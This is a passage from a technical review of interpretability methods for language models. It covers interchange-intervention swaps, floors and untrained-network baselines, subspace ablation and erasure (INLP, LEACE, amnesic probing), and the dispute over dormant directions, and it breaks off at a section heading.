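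The learned subspaces also transferred to new prompts. A subspace trained on the range 5.49–8.49 dollars had an IIA of 94% on that range and 95% on the range 2.51–5.51. The IIA for both boundaries was 83% when irrelevant text preceded the prompt, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The True/False result matters more, because a subspace that merely pushed the model towards the word "Yes" should have failed. However, the IIA fell in the top three layers at the last position, which suggests that the model combines the comparison with the wording of the answer only there.

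In successful runs, each two-valued variable took up 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200–400 dimensions. Training settled at this width, but a much narrower subspace might have worked as well.

Swaps can also fail when the subspace is large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in written-out addition. It strictly controlled the pairs so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. In two checkpoints of a model, the method kept just over half of the dimensions, but only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out swaps gave the predicted answer.

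Such a failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't compute a carry. The model might store the carry at another position, in several copies or in a non-linear form, or the optimization might have stopped at a poor solution. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about their method and add that it can only test algorithms that somebody has thought of.

### Floors and ceilings

An IIA of 72% sounds respectable, but for the bracket algorithm it is poor. To see why, consider what happens with no swap at all. Suppose the answers are yes or no, the model's accuracy is a, and the algorithm predicts a changed answer for a fraction f of the pairs. The unswapped model agrees with the algorithm on

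(1 − f)a + f(1 − a)

of the pairs. With f = 1/2 this is 50% for any a. If the answer should change in only a third of the pairs, a model with 85% accuracy scores about 62% without any intervention. Wu and colleagues measured floors by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. The floors were about 50% for the two boundary algorithms and about 60% for the other two, and they attribute the difference to how often the swap should change the answer.

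Wu and colleagues colour their charts by where each IIA falls between this floor and the model's task accuracy. Applying the same scale to their best scores gives the following:

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Floor | Share of the way from floor to task accuracy (85%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left boundary | 90% | 50% | 114% |
| Left and right boundary | 86% | 50% | 103% |
| Bracket identity | 72% | 60% | 48% |
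| Midpoint distance | 70% | 60% | 40% |

The gap between the good algorithms and the bad ones is much wider here than in the raw figures. Every score is still partly due to selection, because it is the best over many layers, positions and random starts. A fair baseline would be selected in the same way.

A random rotation is one way to get a matched random subspace, but this control is weaker than it seems. In a d-dimensional stream, a random k-dimensional subspace carries on average only k/d of the squared length of the difference between the source and base activations. Swapping one random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream therefore moves the activation by only about 1/64 of the length of that difference. The candidate subspace may carry far more of the difference, and swapping it could have a larger effect for that reason alone.

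*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem in an experiment that deleted a subspace during fine-tuning. The random control matched the deleted subspace in dimension and layers but removed a much smaller share of the stream, so it could not separate the effect of removing that particular subspace from the effect of removing any subspace the model uses heavily. The experiment also drew only one random subspace, so it doesn't show how much results vary between random subspaces. A stricter control for a swap would draw many random subspaces that each carry about as much of the difference between source and base activations as the candidate does.

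Swapping the whole vector (P = I) shows how much the chosen position can affect the output. If the base and source differ only in the variable, this result serves as a ceiling for subspaces at that position. For example, if swapping the entire activation at the subject's position turns *is* into *are* in 60% of such pairs, a subspace there with an IIA of 58% captures nearly all of the position's effect, and the rest of the information must be elsewhere in the model. A subspace that scores far above the whole vector is suspicious because it may contain a dormant direction, which hardly varies across natural inputs but changes the output when an intervention moves it.

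When the paired inputs differ in several ways, swapping a subspace can score higher than swapping the whole vector. In the hierarchical equality task, swapping all of layer 1 gives the source's answer. Under the algorithm, the answer should instead come from comparing the source's left equality with the base's right one. With independent and balanced inputs, these two answers agree half the time, so the whole-vector swap scores 50%, while swapping the correct subspace scores 100%.

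The model's task accuracy is a less strict limit. If the model often fails the task unaided, it will usually also fail to match an ideal algorithm after a swap. But this limit can be exceeded, as the 90% for the left boundary shows. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than its own computation did. They also ran swaps on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, and the IIA still reached 71%. They take this as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the answer. Alternatively, the learned subspace may do part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues raise this possibility for their own linear maps, some of which scored higher than the model did on the task.

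### If the map may be non-linear

DAS looks for a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require one. It asks only for some invertible map φ that turns activations into coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of the coordinates, and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into an activation. Sutter and colleagues' proof that an unrestricted φ can match any network to any algorithm for the same task has five premises:

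1. The set of possible inputs is countable. This holds for language models, whose inputs are finite strings of tokens.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random initial weights, assuming exact arithmetic. They also found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a trained equality network.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it. In principle a language model's last matrix can make some tokens impossible to rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.
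4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof constructs φ as something like a lookup table. By the first two premises, φ can give each natural activation its own number in every coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole input. After a swap, some coordinates identify the source and others the base. No natural input produces such a mixture, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation. The proof uses one from which the network produces the output the algorithm predicts, which exists by the third premise. In a swapped run, the algorithm's intermediate steps therefore take place entirely inside φ, and the network only needs to be able to produce each answer from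 some activation.

Sutter and colleagues call such a map a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't establish whether training can find one. So they trained invertible neural networks to serve as φ. On the hierarchical equality task, the drop in layer 3 disappeared, and the IIA for the equality algorithms was close to perfect in all layers. On an untrained network, which can't do the task, the most complex maps still gave an IIA above 80%.

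The algorithm that stores w stayed near 50% even with these maps, although the theorem covers it too. The trained map reached over 99% on 1,000 training pairs but no more than 55% on 1.28 million, which suggests that it was too small to hold the lookup table. A search with a finite map therefore fits fewer algorithms than the theorem allows, but no one knows in advance how many fewer.

Sutter and colleagues also tested indirect object identification, a standard task for small language models. The model reads a sentence such as *Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to* and should continue with *Anna*. The algorithm they tested stores one binary variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer. With non-linear maps, the IIA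 was 100% for untrained models of every size. They could also align the algorithm with the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the largest maps gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to do the task well only around step 3,000.

These untrained models violate the fifth premise, so the experiments go further than the theorem in that respect, but they fall short of it because their result did not extend to new names. In the main experiments, the training and test sentences were different but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they found no alignment for the untrained model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map scored reasonably high. The 100% on untrained models thus seems to depend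 on names used to train the map. Splitting held-out data by name would have revealed this dependence, just as splitting by noun reveals that a number probe has memorized words.

### What linear subspaces buy and what they assume

The proof depends on the freedom to choose a convenient activation for each swap. Restricting φ to a rotation removes that freedom, because once P is fixed, the formula determines the result of every swap, including mixtures that no natural input produces.

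Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks trained to compute (A and B) or (B and C), where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. This is equivalent to B and (A or C), so two algorithms give identical answers using different intermediate variables. They trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. Linear maps gave that algorithm a perfect IIA and the second about 75%. In a network trained on the second algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm 100% and the first about 65%. Non-linear maps almost erased both differences. The linear restriction therefore helps identify the right algorithm, but since the wrong one can still score about 75%, a moderately high IIA isn't strong evidence that a network uses a given algorithm.

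Swapping only a linear subspace assumes that the model stores the variable in that subspace and stores everything that should stay fixed outside it. The variable's values can form any shape within the subspace and need not be linearly separable, because a swap copies all the subspace's coordinates at once.

Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle in a plane, with day j at (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7). If the base is day 0, at (1, 0), and the source is day 2, at (−0.22, 0.97), swapping both coordinates moves the base exactly to day 2. Swapping only the first gives (−0.22, 0), which is well inside the circle and corresponds to no day. DAS can therefore find the plane if k is at least 2, even though the values lie on a curve. Sutter and colleagues cite the circle as evidence of non-linear encoding, but they also report the reply that the linear representation hypothesis allows multidimensional features.

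The same flexibility explains the result with BERT and word pairs. A subspace that encodes two words also determines whether one entails the other, so a swap can transfer the relation before the model has computed it. A wider subspace can hold more of the information needed to compute a variable without holding the variable itself.

Linear swaps fail when the model entangles the variable with something else. If a vector's length gave the number and its direction gave the noun, every subspace that carried the number would also carry information about the noun. Researchers have found non-linear codes of roughly this kind in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. That is some reason to start with linear maps,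 but it partly reflects the methods, since a search restricted to linear subspaces will mostly find variables that lie in them.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead, because some link features that have no causal connection in the model and so imitate the variable the experimenter is looking for. More expressive maps make this more likely, and in one task such a map could let the subject's gender control the verb's number. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail on a difficult task. The two positions are compatible if experimenters who use a more expressive map also measure how well it does where there is no variable to find.

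### The untrained-network baseline

An untrained network with the same architecture, width and number of layers as the trained one provides that measurement. It has learned nothing, so any IIA above the no-swap floor comes from the search. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks for the equality task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as a check that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. But the rise in wide networks suggests that, with enough random directions to choose from, even a linear search finds some that partly produce the behaviour. This is relevant to large language models, whose residual streams are thousands of dimensions wide.

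Wu and colleagues ran the same check on LLaMA-7B, the model Alpaca was made from, with random weights. The IIA at the first layer ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The higher-scoring subspaces made the model output "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and Wu and colleagues could just as easily find one that made it output "dog" or "give". The IIA dropped to 0% on all the changed prompts that the trained model had passed, and also on a second random network.

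Without a baseline from an untrained network, a reader cannot tell whether an IIA of 69% reflects the model or the optimizer. Every report of an IIA should include this baseline, because the optimizer's contribution depends on the width of the stream, the size of the subspace, the number of training pairs and the flexibility of the map, which vary between studies. For a fair comparison, the untrained network has to go through the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer, position and random start, and be tested on the same held-out pairs and changed prompts.

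A low score on the untrained network doesn't show that DAS has found the variable in the trained one. A trained model contains many more directions that influence verbs or yes-or-no answers, and DAS can exploit these even if none of them stores the variable. Two further controls use the trained model. Wu and colleagues also trained Boundless DAS on the token just before the amount, where the model could not yet have compared the amount with anything. Sutter and colleagues note that others have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction by making the search fit an arbitrary assignment of outputs. If DAS scores nearly as well on the arbitrary assignment as on the real one, the high IIA shows only that the search is flexible.

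## Removing a subspace to test whether the model needs it

Swapping a subspace's contents can show that they are enough to change the model's output, but not that the output normally depends on them. Che and Li call a claim of such dependence "use". Researchers usually test use with ablation. They delete the subspace's contents while the model runs and measure how much worse the model performs. A large drop in performance suggests that the model needs the variable, and no change suggests that it doesn't. Both inferences assume that the deletion removed the variable and little else, which is often false.

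### Deleting by projection

Ablation by projection replaces the activation h with

h′ = (I − P)h.

With V = (0.6, 0.8), the singular activation (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6) and the plural activation (0, −2.5) becomes (1.2, −0.9). Both now have coordinate 0 along V, so a later layer that reads only this coordinate receives the same value for both. Mean ablation instead sets the coordinates to their average over many inputs, h′ = (I − P)h + Pμ, where μ is the mean activation. In this example the average is 0, so the two edits are identical.

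In a real model the average is rarely 0. Suppose singular sentences have the coordinate 8 and plural ones 12. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such edits on one scale. Take two matched inputs with coordinates a and a′ and midpoint m. Setting the coordinate of the input at a to some value v is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the coordinate unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner sentence's value. Mean ablation sets the coordinate to 10, which is a dose of 0 for both sentences. Zero ablation is a dose of 5 for the singular sentence and −5 for the plural one, so both become five times as singular as the singular sentence was originally. If the model keeps a second copy of number elsewhere, that copy can determine the verb under mean ablation. Zero ablation may override the copy and produce singular verbs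 everywhere, which would wrongly suggest that the model needs the subspace.

Mean ablation can still favor one value of the variable. With three singular sentences for every plural one, the average is 9, which is closer to the singular value than to the plural one. The model may also never produce the average on any input, which is a reason to swap in the value it produces on another input instead.

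*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs ablation with its reverse, h′ = Ph, which keeps only the subspace, and compares both with random subspaces of the same dimension. The reverse test suits a wide subspace that might hold everything needed for an answer. A subspace for grammatical number would fail it even if the subspace did store number, because the model also needs information about which verb to write.

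### Iterative nullspace projection

Deleting the direction that a probe has found often leaves the variable readable. In the earlier example of correlated noise, the class means differ by (1, 0), and the best probe reads along (1, −0.8) with 80% accuracy. After that direction is deleted, the class means still differ by 0.47 standard deviations along the remaining direction, (0.8, 1), and a new probe scores 59%. If the means were four times as far apart, the new probe would score 83%.

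Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, repeats the deletion until nothing readable is left:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the activations. Its weights form a matrix W, with a single row if the variable has two values.
2. Project every activation onto the null space of W, the set of vectors for which Wh = 0. The classifier now gives the same answer for every input.
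3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

Each classifier's directions are at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the whole series is equivalent to a single projection I − P, where P projects onto the span of the deleted directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, an older set of word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

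The method removes many dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, a second round deletes everything that is left, including the second coordinate, whose mean was the same for both classes from the start.

### Erasure in one step

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) shows why so many deletions are unnecessary. Linear predictors can't beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means coincide, the predictor therefore does no better than a constant guess equal to its output at the shared mean.

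It is therefore enough to delete the difference between the means. Mean projection does this with an ordinary projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalizes the means with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For a variable with two values, its formula reduces to

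h′ = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where δ is the mean difference and Σ the covariance. This reads the variable along the LDA direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the example, with activations centred on zero, mean projection turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₂), while LEACE turns it into (0.8h₂, h₂) and so keeps the part of h₁ that h₂ predicts. The average squared change is 0.61 instead of 1.25. Because LEACE reads and subtracts along different directions, it isn't an ablation of the form (I − P)h with P = VVᵀ.

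LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT. INLP removed 360, but a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses six linguistic properties by erasing each one separately from its final representations and measuring how well it still predicted words. In the setting where BERT could see the word it had to predict, its accuracy was 94% before erasure. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing this property left word prediction at 94%. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered it to 62%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much erasure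 hurt word prediction.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls. One deleted the same number of random directions. The other gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, reasoning that the labels couldn't make up for the loss of any other information. For dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical role, accuracy recovered from 7% to only 74%, so INLP had removed other useful information too.

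*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment on three of the properties with three erasure methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, its accuracy after an equal number of random projections.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
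| Dependency labels | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

For the first two properties, INLP did less harm than random projections, so the large accuracy drops it caused are not evidence that BERT uses either property. For dependency labels, it applied 779 projections to a 768-dimensional space, which may have left very little of the activation. Mean projection and LEACE needed only 41, and their random controls did almost no harm. The estimated importance of dependency labels fell from 85 percentage points with INLP to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so the size of the accuracy drop depends on the removal method as well as on the model.

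### The refit check

Deleting only the probe's direction avoids most of this damage and is common in probing studies. Jiang tested whether it removes the variable. The check requires only fitting a new probe from scratch on the ablated activations at the same layer. If the variable is gone, the new probe should fail.

The main experiments used three tasks in which a model reads a string of symbols and tracks a known variable:

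- Parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- S₃: the combined effect of a series of permutations of three objects.
- Dyck: how many brackets are open at each point in a bracket sequence.

Jiang trained four-layer models of width 128 in five designs: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba. To test larger models, Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and the pretrained Mamba-130M on the tasks.

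In 58 of 60 runs of the small models, deleting one direction left the refitted probe within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. For example, accuracy was 1.000 before and after for the transformer on Dyck, and it went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. Deleting every direction that the original probe used, up to ten on Dyck, didn't make the refitted probes fail either.

In Jiang's two-copy example, the activation is h = (y, y). Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate and an experimenter sets that coordinate to zero. The activation becomes (0, y), and a refitted probe reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model fails the task if its later layers read the first coordinate and is unaffected if they read the second. Since y is still in the activation either way, neither result shows whether the model needs y.

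Copies of a variable in a real model carry different noise, so deleting the direction a probe reads may not remove both copies. Let y be 1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first copy and 0.2 in the second. The best probe then reads along (4, 1), because it gives more weight to the less noisy copy. Deleting that direction leaves about (−0.18y, 0.71y), from which a new probe still recovers y with 99.99% accuracy. The mean difference lies along (1, 1) whatever the noise, so deleting (1, 1) equalizes the means in one step. If both copies were noiseless, a probe could also read along (1, 1), and deleting that direction would remove both copies.

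The effect of deleting a single direction is therefore hard to interpret. On Dyck, one deletion reduced a model's task accuracy by close to a third. On Parity and S₃, no deletion reduced accuracy by more than 4.9%, which an experimenter might have taken as proof that the models didn't use the variable.

### What a fuller erasure costs

Jiang then ran INLP until a new probe fell to chance or the number of deleted directions reached a cap, and removed the whole subspace from the running model. The effect is measured as a relative drop, (clean − ablated)/(clean − chance), which is 1 when the model is reduced to guessing. The small models needed the apparently idle variables for most of their performance on Parity and S₃. The drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and design, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension caused a drop of at most 0.04.

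For the pretrained models, with a cap of 256 of the 768 directions, the results were:

| Model and task | Refitted probe (chance) | Relative drop | Random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 54% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 64% (50%) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 42% (9%) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 49% (9%) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The two Parity results are good evidence that the models need something in the erased subspace, but they are less precise than they look. Results varied widely between training runs (the standard deviations are 0.35 and 0.19), and the erasure reached chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on what a complete erasure would cause. That is right only if the deletion did no other harm. The control doesn't fully rule out such harm, because the random subspaces matched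 the erased ones in dimension but not in how much of the activation they carried.

The Dyck results show how the random control fails when the subspace is large. In the small transformer, deleting 100 of 128 directions caused a drop of 0.93, but deleting a random subspace of that size caused a drop of 0.59. At 32 directions the drops were 0.83 and 0.04, a much clearer comparison. Reporting the drop at several sizes would show when deleting a random subspace starts to do damage.

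### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer in turn. On Dyck, the layer where the probe was most accurate was never the layer where the deletion did most harm:

| Model | Most readable layer | Relative drop there | Most fragile layer | Relative drop there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
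| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |

These tests delete only a single direction, which doesn't remove the variable, so they measure how fragile each layer is, not where the model needs the variable. Elazar and colleagues and *LEACE* found a similar mismatch with fuller erasures, but in the opposite order. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, while probes read it best at earlier layers. Neither order seems to hold across models, so the layer where a probe works best is a poor guide to where to intervene.

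The best layer may not be well defined. Jiang's small models reached perfect accuracy on Dyck at two to four consecutive layers. In Mamba, the best layer was 2 in two of the four training runs and 3 in the other two. Deleting the subspace reduced performance by 12–14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3, so averaging over the runs would have made this difference between layers look like variation between the models.

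The probe and the ablation must also act on the same vector. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the stream it received, so code that saves only the stream misses that block's output. A similar mismatch can occur in Pythia, because the last entry in its standard list of hidden states has already passed through a final normalization step.

### The bracket-sequence study

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) draw the opposite conclusion about bracket depth in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the next token in sequences with 20 to 40 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the model must know the type of the most recent one still open. Probes also recovered the nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

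Deleting the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Deleting a two-dimensional distance subspace did not lower accuracy, and deleting an eight-dimensional one lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. Deleting random subspaces of the same sizes lowered it by 20 and 49 points. Blocking the last layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1 point. Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable but not necessary.

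The design doesn't pass the refit check, because the study doesn't report training a new probe after the deletion. A new probe would probably have recovered at least depth, given Jiang's results on a similar task. The original distance probe was also poor. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared error was larger than if it had always predicted the average. Deleting the directions it found is therefore unlikely to have erased distance.

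The deletion may also have come too late to affect how the model retrieves the matching bracket. Copying activations between runs showed that the model has already retrieved it once the last layer's attention has run, but the probes read the output of the last block, and the directions may have been deleted there too. Sharma and colleagues also removed the same directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes where to attend. This cut attention to the matching opening bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is all of the attention. By their own account, then, the model uses these directions to find the opening bracket.

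The conclusion about depth may still be correct, since the type of the last open bracket is nearly all the task requires. The attention result is stronger because it doesn't depend on a probe. It also held in a small model of subject–verb agreement, where blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model partly used the other layer, and accuracy collapsed only when both links were blocked. But blocking a link removes all the information that travels along it, so the result shows the route that number information takes without showing that a subspace stores it.

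### When nothing changes

A model that uses a variable can still produce the same output after an erasure that passes the refit check. The variable may also be stored at other positions, as number was in Hao and Linzen's sentences, or later layers may rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 points for erasures in the later layers. A refit at the erased layer can't detect whether later layers have rebuilt the variable, so the check should include those layers too.

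Some variables are harder to remove than others. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, deleted sparse-autoencoder features for relations between words. The relation from *dog* to the more general *animal* was hard to suppress, while the relation from *dog* to the more specific *beagle* was easy. They measured suppression with a probe, so the result shows redundancy in what a probe can read, not necessarily in what the model uses.

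Later components may also compensate for the loss, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls self-repair. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 small suppresses the token the model is about to predict, so an ablation that weakens the prediction also weakens the suppression. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components don't switch on in response to damage. They varied the strength of one or two neurons central to true-or-false answers in four language models, and measured how much each of 81 later directions then contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed in proportion to the neurons' strength. Of these, 52 opposed the central neurons, even in the intact model.

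Suppose a subspace that stores grammatical number adds 4 to the gap between the scores for the right and wrong verb forms, a later neuron that responds to the subspace subtracts 1, and a second copy of this information elsewhere adds 2. The gap is 5. Deleting the subspace also removes the neuron's effect, so the gap falls by only 3, to 2, although the subspace itself contributed 4. The model still chooses the right verb, so accuracy doesn't change. The score gap is therefore the better measure, and unchanged accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a subspace.

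Later layers can recover a variable that was erased at one layer, so one response is to erase it at every layer. *LEACE* describes a way to do this, concept scrubbing, which fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, fits the next layer's eraser on the resulting activations, and continues through the network. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69.

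### When performance collapses

A large drop in performance may still come from general damage. In the same experiment, an older erasure method, SAL, raised LLaMA-7B's loss to 3.24 bits, almost twice the loss with LEACE, although both methods prevent linear classifiers from recovering the part-of-speech labels. An experimenter who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated the importance of parts of speech to the model.

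Erasing part-of-speech information from Pythia-12B with LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Losing parts of speech alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so LEACE probably caused other disruption too. The random control didn't reveal this problem. It raised the loss only to 0.63 bits, probably because random directions carry less of the information that the model uses.

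### Codes that linear erasure misses

All these methods remove only the information that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP, which reduced a linear classifier for gender to chance, but a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. The MLPs in a transformer's later layers also have one hidden layer, so they might recover it too.

Linear erasure can leave activations unchanged even when they encode the variable exactly. Let grammatical number n and tense t each be 1 or −1, equally often and independently, and let the model store h = (nt, t). Averaged over both tenses, singular and plural sentences have the same mean, (0, 0). Number is therefore uncorrelated with either coordinate, so LEACE changes nothing, although multiplying the two coordinates gives n. Within past-tense sentences, the first coordinate determines the number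 by itself. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole data set from erasure within each group.

In one of Jiang's runs, on a small Mamba model trained on Parity, linear probes fell to chance after INLP removed 23 directions, but deleting those directions did not hurt the model's performance. The model may have used a non-linear code, or it may not have needed the variable at that layer. On intact activations, Jiang found that non-linear probes improved on linear ones by less than one percentage point at the key layers, but the linear probes already scored above 99% there, which left almost no room for improvement. Fitting a non-linear probe after the erasure would better test whether a non-linear code remained.

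If a non-linear probe can still recover the variable after the subspace is removed, no general method can fix this. Existing methods can hide a variable from particular kinds of non-linear classifiers, but not from other kinds. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide a variable from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data were generated.

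## The dispute over dormant pathways

Erasure can miss a variable that a model uses, while swaps can produce false positives. Swapping a subspace may change the output just as an algorithm predicts, even though the model doesn't use that subspace on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that DAS sometimes finds such subspaces, and they called the result an interpretability illusion. Several of DAS's developers rejected that label. The two sides agree on most of the measurements but disagree about what a successful swap shows.

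### How two useless directions make a successful swap

A swap along a direction v changes the output only if two conditions hold. The base and source must have different coordinates along v, and moving the activation along v must affect the output. A direction that stores the variable meets both conditions. But v can also be the sum of two directions that meet one condition each:

- A disconnected direction differs between base and source, but setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged.
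- A dormant direction hardly differs between natural inputs, so swapping it does almost nothing, but setting it to some other value would change the output.

Swapping along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has little or no effect. When the swap is along their sum, the difference in the disconnected direction determines how far the activation moves, and part of that movement is along the dormant direction.

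Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = x·w₁ with w₁ = (1, 0, 1), and outputs w₂·h with w₂ = (0, 2, 1). The hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is x. The value h₁ copies the input but has an output weight of 0, so it is disconnected. The value h₂ has an output weight of 2 but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

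Take a source with x′ = 5 and a base with x = 1. Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ alone, goes as follows:

1. The source activation minus the base activation is (5, 0, 5) − (1, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 4).
2. The coordinate of this difference along v is 4/√2.
3. Multiplying the coordinate by v gives (2, 2, 0).
4. Adding this to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1).
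5. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is right, but h₃ still has its base value of 1. The extra 4 comes from h₂, which is now 2, although it is 0 for every input to this network. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA along v is 100%.

Ablation doesn't expose the problem. Projecting v out of (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), which reduces the output to 0, just as deleting h₃ does. An experimenter who ran both tests would conclude that v is sufficient for the output and that the network needs it.

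### Why MLP layers should contain such directions

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common among the neurons of MLP layers. These neurons affect the rest of the model only through the matrix W_out, which in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers. The null space of W_out therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations along any direction in it has no effect on the rest of the model.

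Suppose that one attention head writes a variable into the residual stream, a later head reads it, and an MLP layer between them plays no part. The MLP still reads the stream, so its neurons vary with the variable, and some of that variation should fall in the null space of W_out, which gives the disconnected direction. Because W_out has full rank, some combination of neurons would also write along the direction that the later head reads, even if the MLP never produces that combination on natural inputs. That combination is the dormant direction. The argument depends only on the MLP's position between the two heads, so it applies to every MLP layer there.

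The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the null space still encodes the variable after the MLP's non-linearity. To test it, Makelov and colleagues compared the geometry of GPT-2 Small's activations before the non-linearity with their geometry in the null space afterwards. The first predicted the second well in every layer but the first layer, with an r² of about 0.8 or more.

They also proved that an equal mix of the two directions works best. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the swap moves the activation along the dormant direction by an amount proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

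### The evidence from GPT-2 Small

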